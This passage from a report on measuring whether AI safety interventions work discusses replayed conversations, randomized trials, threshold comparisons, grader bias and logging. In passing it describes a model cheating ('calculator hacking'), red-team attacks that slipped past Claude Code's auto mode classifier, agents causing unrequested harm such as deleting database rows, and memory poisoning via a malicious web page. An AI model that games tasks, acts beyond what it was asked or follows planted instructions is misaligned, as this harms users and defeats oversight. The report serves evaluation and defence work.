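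Williams and colleagues regenerate only the next reply, which avoids the mismatch but can't show how the user would have responded. They developed the method at OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave, using about 1.3 million real conversations, and it would work equally well for comparing replies with and without a reminder. Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Their worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. They expected a form of cheating they call calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and it appeared in 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, particularly in how tools behaved. Replays of an agent that depends on live files or databases are therefore less reliable than replays of a chat.

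Another option is to simulate the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, had a model play people with conditions such as depression and mania. The first time a chatbot's reply scored 7 or more out of 10 for concerning behaviour, they continued the conversation in two branches, one with the original reply and one with a safer version. Across 482 such conversations, the chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower in the branch with the safer reply, and the difference hadn't clearly faded after five turns.

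The unchanged branch was essential because a milder reply often follows an unusually bad one even without an intervention. But a simulated user may not react as a person in distress would. The model that scored the later replies could also read the rest of the branch, including the message the researchers had replaced, which may have influenced its scores.

A replay can also include a placebo. Raj's random steering vectors served as placebos, as did vectors built from examples with shuffled labels. For a reminder, the placebo would be an irrelevant note of the same length in the same place. If the note works as well as the reminder, the reminder's wording isn't what helps.

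### Random assignment

The strongest evidence comes from randomly assigning real users to receive the intervention or not. On average, this balances every other difference between the groups, including ones the operator hasn't thought of.

*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking with a chatbot could reduce abusive behaviour on Reddit. The researchers invited people whose toxic comments moderators had removed, and 893 took part. Some talked about their behaviour with one of five versions of a chatbot, while a control group agreed to take part but had no conversation. The transcripts looked promising, as 21% of participants reflected on what they had done and some expressed remorse. Over the next month, however, the chatbot groups' toxic behaviour didn't differ significantly from the control group's.

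Anyone who had read only the conversations would have called the intervention a success. The trial doesn't prove that the chatbots had no effect. Its response rate was 12%, so it covers only people willing to talk, and its chatbots date from 2023 and 2024. Still, the trial is a good reason to be suspicious of any intervention whose only evidence is that the conversation improved.

Random trials need many sessions when failures are rare. Let p₁ be the failure rate without the intervention and p₂ the rate with it. The usual approximation for the number of sessions in each group is

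n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless intervention would appear to make a difference in one trial out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.014875 / 0.000025, or about 4,700 sessions per group. The operator would expect about 47 failures in one group and 23 or 24 in the other.

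| Failure rate without the intervention | Failure rate with it | Sessions needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | about 470,000 |

A large chat service could run even the test in the last row, but it would have to find out how nearly a million sessions ended. It can reduce that work by assigning sessions to groups only when the trigger fires. In the earlier example, where about 2% of the detector's flags are correct, showing that an intervention halves the failures would take about 2,300 flagged sessions per group. The detector would have to process over a million sessions to produce that many flags, but staff would need to check the outcomes of only about 4,600.

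The operator should usually assign people rather than individual sessions, because someone who gets a reminder on Monday may behave differently on Tuesday even without one. Assigning people requires more sessions than the table suggests, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other.

### When withholding an intervention is wrong

A randomized trial withholds the intervention from some people, which is sometimes unacceptable. If a user has described a plan to kill themselves, an operator shouldn't decide at random whether to mention a crisis line. The same applies to requests for help with a weapon, where the people at risk haven't consented. Weilnhammer and colleagues used simulated users partly because it would be unethical to test some of their questions on real users.

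A trial is much easier to justify when nobody knows whether the intervention helps. Anthropic's long-conversation reminder might protect some users and insult others, and a chat without it isn't obviously more dangerous. Giving an untested intervention to everyone can also harm people, as the MiniMax result shows, and leaves the operator with no comparison group for detecting the harm.

If it would be wrong to leave some people without the intervention, the operator can compare two versions of it, such as a crisis message that gives a phone number and one that also offers to help the user contact a friend. If a new feature has to reach users in stages, the operator can choose at random who gets it first. Any such trial needs a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

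### Just above and just below a threshold

An operator can sometimes estimate an intervention's effect by comparing what happens next in conversations that score just above and just below its threshold. If the threshold is a classifier score of 0.80, a conversation that scores 0.801 is probably much like one that scores 0.799, but only the first receives the intervention. The comparison is therefore close to a randomized trial, and the operator doesn't have to withhold any intervention it would otherwise have made.

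The clearest published example comes from content moderation. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, used a dataset of 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the commenter.

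Other systems sometimes deleted comments below the threshold or kept comments above it. To allow for this, the researchers divided the jump in later behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the share of comments deleted. Suppose the share deleted rises from 10% to 60% at the threshold, and people whose comments score just above it later break the rules 0.05 fewer times on average than those just below it. The estimated effect of a deletion is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1 fewer violations.

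For people without a recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by about 0.12, compared with an average of 0.23 among people just below the threshold. The reduction was still there after 28 days, although people were by then commenting about as often as before. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect.

The design measures the effect only at the threshold. A fallback might do little for borderline requests and a great deal for blatant ones, or the reverse. The design also compares an intervention with whatever happens just below the threshold, which at Facebook's higher threshold usually meant hiding the comment rather than taking no action. Because the study measured rule-breaking by Facebook's own enforcement, someone who had learned to disguise threats would have appeared to have stopped breaking the rules.

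In chat, a classifier that checks the whole conversation with every message may score it 0.79 now and 0.81 a minute later, so many of the "untreated" conversations would receive the intervention one turn late. The comparison would then tend to understate the intervention's effect.

### The retest of auto mode

Auto mode in Claude Code has had more testing than most interventions. Besides the study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic reports a two-week pilot in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared attacks that got past auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public.

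Apollo then tested the new version of the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would miss 60 of those and about 18 of the other 880, so the total missed would fall from 120 to 78. Anthropic reports that the miss rate for seen and unseen attacks together fell from 12% to 7%.

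Testing on unseen attacks is good practice, because a developer can easily fix only the examples it was shown. But the same team produced both sets, and another team's attacks might differ more. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attacks or say whether the stronger classifier also blocks more harmless actions. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot without figures. The retest also addresses only the first of the four questions, because catching an attack in a recorded session doesn't show what the agent would have tried next.

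### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes closer to answering the last question. The company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

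Anthropic found this large gap in real work at every level of severity, but the gap alone doesn't show that auto mode caused it. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so people in both groups had chosen their modes. If many people switch to manual approval when they work on live infrastructure, as one of Vorwerck's engineers does, the manual group will include more of the work that could cause severe harm.

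The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with severe harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, and caught all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

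Other biases could make auto mode's advantage look smaller than it is. For example, auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, which gives each session more chances to go wrong. A randomized trial would settle the question. Anthropic could have run one when it changed the default in August, by giving a random half of users the new setting a few weeks before the rest.

### What happens after the session

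An intervention can work at first and fail later. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that learn from experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a score for immediate blocking doesn't show whether the underlying cause was fixed. If a malicious web page plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, the software may block the first email the agent tries to send, but the instruction stays in memory and can affect a later session. The operator has to put the agent in a similar situation later and see what it does. For conversations, Shnaidman's comparison with a clean version of the same exchange is a good standard, because a model can stop repeating a false claim and still be biased towards it.

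Users who leave can make an intervention look better than it is. Suppose an operator tests a warning. Without it, 20 of 100 conversations end badly. With it, 40 of 100 people leave at once, and 12 of the remaining 60 conversations end badly. Bad endings appear to have fallen from 20 to 12, but the rate among people who stayed is still 20%. Because the outcomes for the 40 who left are unknown, the total number of bad outcomes could be anywhere from 12 to 52. The operator should count everyone in the group they started in and report the missing outcomes as missing.

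Some users who leave after an intervention will open a new chat. If the operator evaluates each session separately, the abandoned session looks like a success and the new one like an unrelated case. Linking sessions by account solves this for most users, but not for those who make another account.

Suspending an account hides outcomes even more. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the Tumbler Ridge shooter kept talking to ChatGPT from a second account after the first was banned. An audit of the banned account alone would have found a correct flag and a completed ban. CP24 (2026) reports that the shooter evaded OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return. OpenAI promised to improve that system in its letter to the Canadian government. An operator can't follow everyone it removes, so it should record the outcome of a ban as unknown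 unless it has evidence of what happened next.

### Graders that share the model's errors

Since people can't read thousands of conversations, operators usually have a model judge the outcomes, and that model may share the faults of the one it judges. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade other models in the GPT-5 series. If both models classify flattery as kindness, the grader will miss it with and without the intervention, and the operator will conclude that the intervention does nothing. An intervention that makes replies sound more like the grader's own could also raise scores without any improvement that users would notice.

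Comparing a model's ratings with people's helps, though people disagree too. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate chatbot replies. The model's ratings correlated with a clinician's at 0.49, while two clinicians' ratings correlated at 0.41. The model was therefore about as good a guide to one clinician's opinion as another clinician would be, but neither is very reliable for a single reply. Averages over many replies are more reliable, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

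The result can also depend on which models run the test. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Anthropic models both to play the users and to score the replies. When they retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5 in both roles, its score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9, on a scale where 1 is the best possible. It still had the lowest score of the nine chatbots.

Graders also report problems that don't exist. Wu's monitor once reported that a document was cut off, when the monitor had received only the beginning and end. Wu now discards any accusation that doesn't include an exact quote from the document. An operator can add two easy precautions: hiding from the grader which sessions received the intervention, and having people check a random sample that includes sessions the grader passed.

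### What to log

Most of these comparisons are impossible if the operator didn't save the right information at the time. For each intervention, the log should hold:

- **The trigger and its score.** Without scores for cases just below the threshold, nobody can compare them with cases just above it.
- **Versions.** These cover the model, the classifier, the system prompt and the intervention itself. Williams and colleagues couldn't cleanly separate the effect of a new model from that of system-prompt updates made during the same period.
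- **The exact change.** For a reminder this is the full text and its position, for steering the vector, layers and strength, and for a fallback the model that took over.
- **The original context.** A replay has to start from what the model read before any edit.
- **The duration.** The log should show when the intervention started and ended, and how many replies or actions it affected.
- **The result.** This includes what the agent or user did next and whether the task was finished, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.
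- **Any appeal.** The operator should record the complaint, who reviewed it and what they decided.

The operator should also log sessions in which the trigger fired but the operator deliberately did nothing, since these are the comparison group in a trial. Some of the stored conversations will be about illness, crime or suicide, so the operator should restrict who can read them and delete them when they are no longer needed for the audit.
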